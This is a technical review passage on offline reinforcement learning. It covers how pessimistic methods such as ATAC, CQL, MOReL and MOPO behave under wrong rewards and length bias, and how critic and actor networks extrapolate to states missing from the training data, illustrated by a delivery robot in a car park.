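Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents. Their main tests used simulated walking robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets have a length bias because runs end when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The table below gives scores (0 for a random policy, 100 for an expert), with the average number of steps per run in brackets. "Medium" data come from one moderately good policy, and "replay" data come from many policies of varying quality.

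| Dataset and method | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 (808) | 88.1 (840) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Hopper medium, IQL | 57.4 (571) | 43.0 (446) | 53.1 (539) | 59.0 (595) | 63.0 (631) |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85.0 (851) | 46.3 (504) | 55.0 (595) | 36.9 (447) | 89.0 (962) |
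| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 86.8 (977) | 86.4 (990) | 76.6 (1,000) | 76.8 (998) | 72.7 (1,000) |
| Walker2d medium, IQL | 78.4 (930) | 39.3 (517) | 62.8 (831) | 72.0 (977) | 53.3 (739) |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 (991) | 2.1 (130) | 2.0 (105) | 1.2 (87) | 14.5 (322) |
| Hopper replay, ATAC | 101.5 (1,000) | 99.4 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |
| Hopper replay, IQL | 61.0 (599) | 6.1 (101) | 16.5 (223) | 1.5 (22) | 3.5 (88) |
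| Hopper replay, CQL | 79.7 (802) | 4.4 (116) | 1.9 (25) | 7.6 (218) | 5.8 (154) |

The policy that produced the medium Hopper data stayed up for 457 steps on average, and plain imitation for 541. ATAC stayed up for nearly the full 1,000 with any of the wrong rewards. On data from a random Hopper policy, which fell after 22 steps on average, ATAC lasted 79 steps with the true rewards and 959 with the negated ones. Its score was still only 30.5, because a high score also requires moving forward.

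The second column of numbers matters most for CQL and IQL. In every dataset with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final transition in which the robot falls. Had they kept it, a policy could have "stayed in the data" by falling over. Deleting the falls lowers CQL's score on Walker2d from 81.4 to 2.1 even with the true rewards. Replacing those rewards with zeros lowers it only slightly further, to 2.0, so most of the damage seems to come from the deletion.

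Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable without terminal signals. This fits the endpoint problem, because the original data label each fall as the end of the task, and deleting the fall leaves a recording that stops just before it. ATAC kept the robot upright without this label, but CQL and IQL often didn't. CQL and IQL seemed to avoid falls when trained on the original data, but this may depend more on the recorded failures than on pessimism about what the data lack.

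Wrong rewards also hurt ATAC on the replay data. Those runs contain many ways to remain upright, some much better than others, so staying in the data no longer determines how the agent moves. Every HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. On a mixture of medium and expert HalfCheetah data, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with true rewards to between 41.0 and 46.4 with wrong ones, below the data's average of 64.4.

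Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data can hurt when the rewards are poor. In apparent contrast, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that training on random solutions to scheduling problems worked well because they showed the results of many alternative choices. But that advantage shrank or reversed when the data lacked complete runs or the rewards did not match the objective. Both findings suggest that the learned policy depends more on the rewards when the data are broad.

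Two features of the walking experiments weaken the case for pessimism as the explanation. First, although Li and colleagues trained without the true rewards, they used true scores to choose each method's settings from at most four combinations, separately for each dataset and reward type. Second, decision transformer, which predicts actions from past states and a target return, also kept robots upright for longer than in the data. On the Hopper replay data with zero rewards, it lasted 742 steps, compared with 197 in the data and 345 for plain imitation. Li and colleagues say this method has no notion of pessimism, so a robot's long survival does not by itself prove that pessimism caused it.

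### Reaching goals and avoiding costs

The Meta-World tests used 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 110 runs, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise. Failed runs timed out after 500 steps, while successful ones ended with a terminal signal. This creates a length bias even though successful runs are short, because the algorithm treats a reached goal as a place where the arm can stay forever.

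With random or negated rewards, every recorded step had a reward of at least zero, so long failures appeared to earn more reward than quick successes. ATAC still inserted the peg in 83% of trials with random rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 82% with true rewards and 58% for imitation. It opened the drawer in 35% of trials with zero rewards and 72% with true rewards, both below imitation's 88%. CQL's success at opening a door fell from 82% with true rewards to between 0% and 12% with wrong ones. IQL's success fell less sharply on most tasks.

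Li and colleagues partly created this length bias by adding terminal signals. They note that the original environment generally has no such bias, since every run lasts 500 steps. Whether a real dataset has a length bias depends on how its operators mark success and when they stop recording.

A third set of experiments tests the safety claim more directly. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which simulated vehicles incur a cost for unsafe behavior, deleted every transition with a cost, and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the best specialized safe-learning method on each dataset. That is a good result for algorithms with no explicit safety constraint, but on the four circle tasks ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

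Those costs suggest that the policies left the data, since the filtered datasets contained no costly transitions. However, there may be no policy that can avoid the gaps left by the deleted transitions. Li and colleagues suspect that safe policies are hard to learn from the circle data, because other methods also struggled there. In the walking tests, the number of steps before a fall is only an indirect sign of staying near the data. Measuring departures directly requires a different kind of experiment.

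### MOReL: a dead end for unknown actions

The model-based methods use a simulated environment with a built-in incentive to stay near the data. MOReL's environment sends every unknown state-action pair to HALT. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in practice, MOReL trains several models and treats a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

HALT gives a reward of −κ at every step forever, so its value is −κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 10 and γ = 0.9, that is −100. An unknown action with an immediate reward of 1 is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. If driving through the car park door is unknown, it has this value. If the model can predict the drive through the door but no action in the car park is known, driving through is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−89) = −79.1. In both cases, the robot prefers a safe alternative worth 2.

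MOReL therefore does not need a recording or an accurate prediction of what lies beyond the door. It adds a transition to HALT wherever its detector flags missing knowledge, and the penalty at HALT lowers the value of the actions that lead there. The detector will miss the gap if all the models make the same wrong prediction.

The penalty also affects choices among familiar actions. Suppose reaching the loading bay by a short route is worth 10, but the robot has a 5% chance of sliding into the car park on the way. A longer route is worth 6 and has no such risk. If the car park is worth −89, the short route has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−89) = 5.05, so the robot takes the longer one. If every action on both routes is common in the records, a constraint on actions alone would not exclude the short route.

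Kidambi and colleagues argue that controlling which states a policy visits is less restrictive than keeping its actions close to the recorded ones. Their method, MOReL, matched or beat the best earlier results on 12 of 20 benchmark datasets, while the strongest earlier method did so on 5.

Their theorem shows what avoidance can cost. Let T be the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. The bound on MOReL's loss compared with that policy includes the term

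2 · Rmax/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ],

where Rmax is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 73 if the best policy takes an unknown action at step 100, 1.3 if it does so at step 500, and 0 if it never does. Steier makes the same point about pessimism in general, which avoids poorly recorded regions even where the true value is high. If the best route to the loading bay crosses the car park, a MOReL robot may never take it.

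### MOPO: a price on uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted to let a policy go beyond the data when the gain justified the risk. They therefore subtract a penalty for the model's uncertainty, λ · u(s, a), from the reward at each simulated step.

The size of the penalty comes from a bound on how much a wrong model can mislead the policy. Yu and colleagues first show that the difference between a policy's return in the model and its true return is γ times the total error in the predicted value of the next state, added up over the policy's simulated path. They bound that error by a constant times the error in the model's transition probabilities. If u is at least as large as the transition error everywhere, then

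true return ≥ return in the model with rewards r − λu.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 1/(1 − γ), so λ is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. A transition error of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 2) then adds a penalty of 9.9 in a single step. Training maximizes the right-hand side, so it favors an uncertain step only if the predicted gain is large enough to offset the penalty.

The penalty affects the values of familiar states through short simulated runs that start from recorded states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-point penalty three steps after the starting action lowers that action's value by 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.7, unless the policy can avoid the penalty by choosing different actions along the way. If the starting state is also the next state of a recorded transition, ordinary backups also lower the value of the recorded action that led to it.

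Unlike MOReL, MOPO allows a policy to take a few risky steps and then return. If two uncertain steps are penalized 1 point each and save 5 points, the policy takes them. MOPO is therefore less restrictive, but it keeps the agent near the data only when the penalty is large enough. The version that Li and colleagues consider has a penalty so large that leaving the data is almost never worthwhile, which defeats part of MOPO's original purpose.

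The guarantee also requires u to be an upper bound on the model's error for every state and action. Yu and colleagues assume this in the theory, but in practice they estimate u heuristically from the spread that the learned model predicts for the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that methods like MOPO typically measure uncertainty due to missing data by comparing several models. The original heuristic doesn't isolate this kind of uncertainty, since a model can also predict a wide spread because the outcome is random. A wet floor with thousands of recorded skids might then get a higher penalty than an unfamiliar floor where the model wrongly predicts smooth driving.

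### Later versions

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues found uncertainty estimates inaccurate in some tasks and designed a method that does not need them. COMBO lowers the critic's values at state-action pairs from simulated runs and raises them at recorded pairs. This extends CQL's approach to states that the model generates, and COMBO trains its actor on those states too. It scored highest on 9 of 12 standard walking and running datasets. The penalty and the actor training both depend on where the simulated runs go, so neither covers a car park that no run reaches.

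*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models*, the MOReL descendant in which HALT has a reward of 0, ends a simulated run when it leaves the trusted region. This discourages leaving when the rewards the policy would miss are positive. But if every step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal, ending the run with a reward of 0 is better than driving for 20 more steps, and the policy could learn to seek out unknown actions. MOReL avoids this by giving HALT a large negative reward.

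*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) takes MOPO's penalty beyond simulated benchmarks to real robots, combining it with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm. Its stated aim is "cautious exploration beyond the behavioral distribution" in the learned model. This caution applies to which simulated steps the policy learns to rely on, not to what a robot does once it is in an unfamiliar state.

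### Arriving outside without choosing to

Like the return guarantees, these results don't cover new disturbances. If people push the robot through the car park door in 2% of runs after deployment, nobody did so during recording, and the robot can't prevent it, then at least 2% of runs will reach states outside the data, however strong the pessimism.

Starting states absent from the data have a similar effect. MOReL's bound includes the term 4 · Rmax/(1 − γ) · D, where D measures the difference between the true starting distribution and the one learned from the data. If 10% of runs start in such states, D is at least 0.1. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, the term then adds at least 40 to the bound, while returns range from −100 to 100. In the constrained problem of Li and colleagues, such a start violates the constraint at the first step, so no policy can satisfy it.

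The same incentive would bring the robot back to the data if it had learned how to return. Under a penalty λ for every step outside the data, the total penalty before discounting is λ for returning after one step and 20λ for staying out for twenty. But, as with PessORL, nothing in the data identifies the actions that lead back, and the theorem compares policies only from the original starting distribution.

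MOReL removes even the incentive to return, because its altered model sends every unknown action to HALT, including one that would really drive the robot back through the door. MOPO can favor returning if its simulated runs reach the car park and its model correctly predicts the way out. Even then, its objective favors returning in a way that earns high reward, which may mean driving fast where stopping would be safer.

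## How neural networks extrapolate beyond their training data

Once somebody has pushed the robot into the car park, its next action depends on what its trained networks output for inputs unlike any in the dataset. The losses and theorems mostly don't determine these outputs, but a network's architecture and the way training adjusts its weights produce recognizable patterns in them. Researchers have studied these patterns mostly in ordinary prediction tasks, where each training input has a fixed correct answer, so applying the findings to critics and actors usually takes an extra inference.

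### Straight lines away from the data

Critics and actors are usually ReLU networks, in which each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. The output is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that within each piece it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. The outermost pieces extend forever, so the output must eventually follow a straight line as the input moves farther out in any one direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how soon this happens.

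Their theorem concerns an input that moves away from the origin (the all-zero input) in a fixed direction v. At distance t, for any further step h,

[ f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ] / h → β as t grows,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining difference from β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealized setting, with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, straight lines fitted their outputs almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 in every case. For TD3+BC, which centers its inputs, "away from the origin" means away from the average recorded state.

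Suppose recorded speeds have a standard deviation of 0.2 meters per second and never exceed 1.4. The critic has correctly learned a value of 5 at the top recorded speed. Near that speed, its estimate rises by 0.5 per standard deviation, because faster robots finish sooner. A robot rolling down a ramp at 3 meters per second is eight standard deviations above the top recorded speed, so a straight-line continuation gives 5 + 8 × 0.5 = 9. At 5 meters per second it gives 14. The true value could be −50, because the robot can no longer brake in time. If the estimate had been falling at the edge of the data, it would have kept falling. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on the trend at the edge of the data, not on how unfamiliar the state is.

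Straight-line extrapolation can be correct. Xu and colleagues prove that a network learns a linear function everywhere if the data cover every direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) adds that a ReLU network can extrapolate a function with corners, such as the absolute value, if the training range includes every corner. Value as a function of speed might have a corner at 2 meters per second, where crashes begin. A ReLU network could represent that corner exactly, but records that end at 1.4 meters per second would not show it.

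Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued roughly along its final slope. A network of sigmoid units, which have bounded outputs, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, both above the largest training value of 9. GELU units, common in transformers, are flat on one side, but the GELU network's output grew in both directions, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

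Linearity also has a consequence for the ranking of actions, which follows from the structure of the network, although none of these experiments tested it. A critic takes the state and the action together. Far enough from the data, the state usually determines which ReLU units are active, and changing the action within its allowed range doesn't switch any of them. The critic then has the form

Q(s, a) = g(s) + u · a.

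Let a be the robot's speed command, from −1 (full speed backward) through 0 (stop) to 1 (full speed forward). The critic's value is highest at a = 1 if u is positive and at a = −1 if u is negative. Unless u is exactly zero, a robot that chose its action by maximizing this value would always move at full speed and never stop, however low g(s) was.

### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, moved toward a constant as the inputs became less familiar. That constant was close to the best prediction a network could make if it had to give the same one for every input, which the researchers call the optimal constant solution. For squared error, this is the average training label, and for a classifier it is the frequency of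 each class in the training data.

The experiments used eight datasets of product reviews and photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy or blurred images, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by different users. The models were convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with one of three losses: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a Gaussian likelihood for predicting a number together with its uncertainty.

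Kang and colleagues measured the shift by training a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Their score is the classifier's average confidence that test inputs came from the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can separate them perfectly. As this score rose, the neural networks' predictions moved closer to the constant under all three losses.

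Kang and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, training aligns each layer's weights with the few directions in which the features of familiar inputs lie. The features of an unfamiliar input partly miss those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. If half the signal survives each of five layers, about 3% is left at the end. Second, the network's bias terms, which don't depend on the input, then dominate the output, and together they come close to the best constant prediction. The researchers checked both parts by measuring the size of the features and computing the output with the features set to zero. The shrinking also occurred in networks with layer normalization.

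Some unfamiliar inputs did not move predictions toward the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than normal images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from their faces, blur moved predictions toward the constant as expected, but impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) made the network predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore still strongly activate a feature that the network uses. They also showed that reversion can make a classifier abstain, but left Q-learning and imitation to future work.

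### Why both patterns can occur

Xu and colleagues move away from the training data by making the input larger and larger in one direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly change the kind of input. Kang and colleagues' theoretical model shows how one network's output can both revert toward a constant and grow with the size of the input. The model consists of ReLU layers without bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. Suppose it outputs 10 for a familiar input of length 1 and only 0.2 for an unfamiliar input of the same length. The second output has almost reverted to the model's constant, which is zero here. If the unfamiliar input is scaled up to length 100, the output is 20. This growth doesn't contradict the theory, which covers only inputs of length 1 or less.

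Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. Class probabilities can't exceed 1, and normalization layers keep features within bounds. A network without normalization layers that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs has neither restriction.

The critics in the standard walking benchmarks fit that last description. Their inputs are short lists of joint angles and speeds, so straight-line growth seems more likely. Reversion seems more likely for a critic that learns from images, such as CQL's in Atari games. A delivery robot's critic could show both patterns, because a camera image of the car park may look strange even when every pixel is in its normal range, while a speed reading can go far outside its range.

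### Updates that move distant values more than nearby ones

A critic differs from an ordinary prediction network because its own outputs appear in its training targets. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied how this makes Q-values grow without limit. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step at one input changes the output at another:

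k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If k(x, x′) is twice k(x, x), a small step that raises the output at x by 0.1 raises it at x′ by about 0.2.

In a plain ReLU network, the effect of changing the output at one point can grow with distance. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel for a two-layer network with two inputs and found that a change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much.

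Suppose the critic's estimate for driving down the corridor is 5, its target is 6, and each training step moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target. The first step raises the estimate by 0.1. If the next action in the target is at a distant point with a ratio of 4.5, its estimate rises by 0.45. With γ = 0.9, the target rises by 0.405, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.305. After ten steps at this rate, the gap is about 14. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. With a single transition, it happens whenever γ · k(x*, x) exceeds k(x, x), where x is the recorded pair and x* is the next state paired with the policy's action there.

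For a whole dataset, they put the same comparison into a matrix,

A = γ · G(X*, X) − G(X, X),

where G contains the kernel values for all pairs of inputs. Values diverge if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. In one run, Yue and colleagues used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the network would fail at step 605, and it did. The analysis assumes that the policy's actions and the shape of the kernel settle down during training. Both did so in their experiments, but they couldn't explain why. They also left out policy constraints and slowly updated target networks, which practical methods use.

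In their experiments, the actions with the highest value estimates always moved to the edge of the allowed range. The critic's linear form would also produce this, although in these experiments it happened at recorded states.

Yue and colleagues also tested what happens when next states are missing from the starting states, by keeping a random 10% or 1% of the transitions in nine walking datasets. If only 1% remain, a transition's successor is missing 99% of the time, so most targets have the endpoint problem and use a value at a state where no loss term trained the critic. With 1% of the data, existing methods scored about 50 to 150 points in total over the nine tasks, where an expert would score about 900. Q-values diverged in all of these methods, including those with conservative value estimates. CQL's penalty at starting states therefore did not reliably keep values down at the states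 that followed.

### What layer normalization changes

Layer normalization shifts and rescales the features in a layer, separately for each input, so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). An input ten times as large therefore no longer produces features ten times as large in the next layer.

In Yue and colleagues' two-input example, the kernel with layer normalization is largest at the training point and shrinks with distance. If the ratio in the corridor example is 0.5 instead of 4.5, the first step reduces the gap from 1 to 0.945. On the 1% datasets, adding layer normalization to the critic raised CQL's total score from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228, but it made little difference on the full datasets.

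Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that if an infinitely wide network has at least one layer-normalization layer and trains to convergence on fixed targets, its expected output stays within a finite bound for every possible input. Without such a layer, some datasets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In small experiments, networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with it soon leveled off.

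This makes extreme values less likely but doesn't guarantee low ones. The bound grows with the size of the dataset, so it may be very loose for a million transitions. In the speed example, a critic that levels off at 7 is more stable than one that reaches 14, but 7 is still higher than any recorded value. The theorem also assumes fixed targets, whereas a critic's targets change as it learns.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this weakness by training critics only on recorded state-action pairs, then searching for the highest-valued action at each recorded state. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible action, recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 to 0.84 across four datasets. The highest-valued actions averaged 0.95 to 0.99 without layer normalization and 0.94 to 0.99 with it. The paper proposes multiplying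 the rewards, which helps a network with layer normalization distinguish recorded actions from others, and training the critic to give low values to impossible actions far outside the allowed range. Both changes are applied only at recorded states, so the critic's values at unfamiliar states, such as the car park, still depend on how the network generalizes.

A further bound applies to actions close to recorded ones. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a recorded action a in state s and another action ã at most ε away. For very wide networks,

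|Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a)| ≤ C · ( √(m · ε) + 2ε ),

where C is a constant and m is the length of the shorter of the two combined state-action vectors. With m = 4, the limit is 0.48C at a distance of 0.04 and 0.22C at a distance of 0.01. A small change in the action can therefore change the estimate only slightly, in either direction. The bound follows from a more general theorem about network outputs, so a similar limit presumably applies to states close to recorded ones. It gives little information about the car park, because it loosens as the distance grows, and a limit on the difference between two values doesn't determine which is higher.

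### How CQL's penalty spreads

The kernel also shows what CQL's penalty does to states where CQL never applies it. At the junction, a step on the penalty lowers the estimate for reversing and raises each turn's by about half as much. These changes come from adjusting weights that also produce the values in the car park, U. For a small step of size η, the change for an action b at U is approximately

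−η · α · [ k(b, reverse) − ½ · k(b, left) − ½ · k(b, right) ],

where each k is the kernel between action b at U and one of the junction actions. This follows from combining CQL's penalty with the definition of the kernel.

The three coefficients in the brackets add up to zero, so the penalty doesn't change b's value if the network relates b equally to all three junction actions. Its value falls if b is more closely related to reversing and rises if b is more closely related to the turns. In the table below, η · α is 1 and the kernel values are made up for illustration.

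| Action at U | Kernel with reversing | Average kernel with the turns | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Accelerate | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The network might relate stopping to reversing because both are rare in the data, and accelerating to the turns because both involve ordinary driving. The penalty would then widen the gap in favor of accelerating. Other kernel values would narrow it. In real training, thousands of recorded states and the Bellman error all contribute such changes, and CQL's objective does not specify their total in the car park. In a plain ReLU network, the changes may even be larger in the car park than at the junction.

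If the critic reverts to a constant instead, the penalty favors common actions. Suppose a discrete-action CQL critic has values that don't depend on the state. The penalty is then lowest when the softmax of those values matches how often each action appears in the data. If 80% of the recorded actions are driving forward and 5% are stopping, forward's value is higher than stopping's by ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. The Bellman error would shift these values, but with a strong penalty the robot would probably drive forward in any unfamiliar state. This prediction is derived from the loss, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained critic.

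In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) examined a CQL critic's value estimates at unseen states in a simulated roundabout. The surrounding traffic was either all cars or all bicycles in training, and a mixture in testing. The critic gave similar values to familiar and mixed traffic. Duan and colleagues compared its estimates for mixed traffic with the returns the agent earned there and concluded that the estimates were unreliable.

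This is useful evidence that CQL doesn't automatically assign low values to unseen states. But it comes from one environment, and mixed traffic is a new combination of familiar vehicles, so such traffic may be only slightly unusual to a network. The measurement also compares values between states, not between actions in the same state.

### What an actor may output

For TD3+BC, IQL and the basic continuous version of CQL, the actor alone determines the robot's action. Actors with a limited range of actions usually end in tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. If the input to tanh grows along a straight line, the action approaches one end of the range. For example, if the input is 0.2 at the edge of the data and rises by 0.3 per standard deviation of speed, the speed command at the edge is tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.2. For the robot on the ramp, eight standard deviations further out, it is tanh(2.6)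 ≈ 0.99, nearly full speed forward. With a negative slope, it would be close to full speed backward.

If the actor reverts to a constant, its loss determines which one. For plain imitation with squared error, the best constant is the average recorded action. If the robot drove at 0.8 for 90% of the recorded steps and stood still for the rest, the average is 0.72, so it would drive through the car park at close to its usual speed. The average may also be an action nobody took, like driving straight ahead at the junction. TD3+BC's value term would shift the constant toward actions with high Q-values, and IQL's weights would shift it toward the better recorded actions. Any of these constants would be a safe default only by coincidence.

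Both predictions are inferences from other kinds of network. The closest measurement comes from *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025), which trained policies on HalfCheetah data of medium or mixed quality, using its own method and an older one based on diffusion models. It then gave each policy states that an expert had visited, which are largely missing from the training data, and compared the policy's actions with the expert's. The mean squared error was between 0.458 and 0.582. If this is an average over the action's dimensions, the typical error is about 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

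The policies therefore act very differently from an expert in those states, but the reason is unclear. A policy trained on mediocre data would differ from an expert even in familiar states, and the test doesn't include a measurement of that difference for comparison. It also doesn't show whether the actions were near the extremes, near the average or somewhere else.

### Conservative value priors

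One way to influence a critic's values far from the data is to choose a default for them. In *Conservative Value Priors*, Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026) start from a prior belief that gives every state-action pair a low mean value μ, and update it with the recorded transitions. The estimate moves toward the true value where the data are informative and stays near μ elsewhere. The actor maximizes the mean of the updated belief rather than a worst-case estimate.

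Their theorem covers deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. If μ is low enough and the prior is uncertain enough, every supported state-action pair has a higher estimate than every unsupported one. A pair is supported if the recorded transitions are sufficient to work out its value under the current policy. If every recording that approaches the car park door stops there, driving toward the door is unsupported, even though it is common in the data. The prior therefore addresses the endpoint problem by discouraging the robot from heading for the door.

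If no recorded transition leads to or from the car park, the estimate for every action there is exactly μ, so it doesn't help choose between stopping and accelerating. The same tie occurs in pessimistic value iteration. The theorem's guarantee that the best-rated action is a supported one applies only to states with at least one supported action.

For larger problems, Valdettaro and colleagues train an ordinary neural critic and add the term

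α · average over s in D, a from π of (Q(s, a) − μ)²

to its Bellman error. Here s includes the next state of each transition, so the term also covers states where a recording stops. Unlike CQL's penalty, it pulls values toward a fixed level. However, the derivation requires applying the prior evenly over all states and actions, which is impractical in high dimensions, so the algorithm applies it only at dataset states. In the car park, the estimate again depends on how the network generalizes, and it could follow a straight line away from μ.

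On 15 walking datasets, the neural version averaged 76.9, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for IQL. Valdettaro and colleagues chose its settings by testing in the true environment and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper.

A smaller experiment shows how a policy acts in unseen states. In mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and μ is 0. Valdettaro and colleagues trained an exact version of their method, which assumes that nearby states and actions have similar values, on four expert runs. The learned policy reached the goal from all 15 evenly spaced starting points, including some in regions without data, where the estimated value stayed low.

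The actor was trained only on states in the dataset, so its behavior in the other regions came from generalization. Trying to reach the goal is harmless in mountain car, but a delivery robot that generalized in the same way would keep driving toward the loading bay through a car park full of people, however low the critic's estimate was.

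## Experiments that measure behavior in states outside the dataset

The predictions so far about the robot in the car park rest on training losses, theorems and networks mostly trained for other tasks. Several experiments test trained policies more directly, in states missing from their training data. Some let a policy run and record where it goes. Others compare its actions with an expert's, start it in a region deleted from the data, or disturb it during a run. The environment stays the same between training and testing.

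### Where CQL and TD3+BC go

Mao and colleagues checked whether trained policies visit states outside the dataset. They trained CQL and TD3+BC on HalfCheetah data, half from a moderately good policy and half from an expert, then ran each policy and collected 50,000 of the states it visited. They also drew 50,000 states from the dataset and plotted all the samples together using t-SNE, a technique that places similar points close together in two dimensions. Both policies visited groups of states that appeared in areas of the plot with no dataset points.

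To estimate how bad the states outside the dataset were, the researchers trained another agent online until it stopped improving and used its value estimates. The values of these states were extremely low, which means that even a good policy would earn little reward from there. Leaving the data was therefore harmful as well as unusual, and neither CQL's penalty nor TD3+BC's imitation term had prevented the runner from doing so.

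The map doesn't show what percentage of states fall outside the data, and its points aren't independent. Every HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so 50,000 states come from about 50 runs. If the runner flipped over early in one run and never got up, that run alone would supply about 2% of the points. The online agent may also have rarely visited such states, so its values there may be partly extrapolated.

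The returns look much less alarming than the map. On this dataset, Mao and colleagues list scores of 75.6 for CQL, 90.7 for TD3+BC, and 91.7 for their own method, which trains the policy to go back to recorded states. Nearly all the states their policy visited overlapped with the data. The CQL and TD3+BC scores come from earlier papers, so they may not belong to the policies shown on the map. If they do, return is a poor indicator of whether a policy stays in familiar states, because TD3+BC left the data and still scored within one point of a method that almost never did.

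### Error in the data and error on the policy's own path

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how far a policy's actions are from an expert's. Let π*(s) be the expert's action in state s. They define

training error = average over s in the training data of (π(s) − π*(s))²

validation error = average over s in held-out recordings of (π(s) − π*(s))²

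evaluation error = average over s that π visits after deployment of (π(s) − π*(s))²

The researchers trained on 95% of the recorded runs and held back 5%. The held-out states are new to the network but come from the same source, so a gap between training and validation error indicates ordinary overfitting. The evaluation states are the ones the policy visits, including some outside the data. The measure needs an expert whose actions make sense in those states too, so for the maze tasks the researchers trained one from starting points all over the maze.

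They then trained IQL on six D4RL tasks and continued training it online, with eight seeds per task. Two tasks involved a four-legged robot in a maze, one a robot arm in a kitchen, and three a robotic hand. Online training supplies data from the states that the policy visits, so it should reduce whichever error limits the policy's performance. In many of the tasks, only the evaluation error fell, while the training and validation errors did not change. Evaluation error was also the best predictor of return.

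Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already do about as well as they can on familiar states, and that performance often depends on generalization to the states a policy meets after deployment. The first conclusion is less secure than the second because their IQL agents used advantage-weighted regression, which can't move beyond the range of recorded actions. The same paper shows that this way of training the policy often fails to make full use of what the critic has learned. Another method might still lower an error that stays flat under such training.

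Evaluation error also depends on both how often the policy enters unfamiliar states and how well it acts in them. Suppose 90% of the states the delivery robot visits are familiar, with an error of 0.01, and 10% are unfamiliar, with an error of 0.81. Its evaluation error is 0.09. If further training teaches it to avoid the car park, so that only 1% of its states are unfamiliar, the evaluation error falls to 0.018, although its actions in the car park are as bad as before. The training error stays at 0.01 throughout, so this would look just like the published result. The experiment therefore shows that the problem lies in the states the policy visits, but it doesn't show whether online training improved the actions in unfamiliar states or made those states rarer.

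Park and colleagues point out that squared distance can also be misleading when several actions are equally good. If the robot can pass a pillar on either side, a policy that goes left where the expert goes right has a large error but does no harm. They still found a strong correlation between evaluation error and performance in their tasks.

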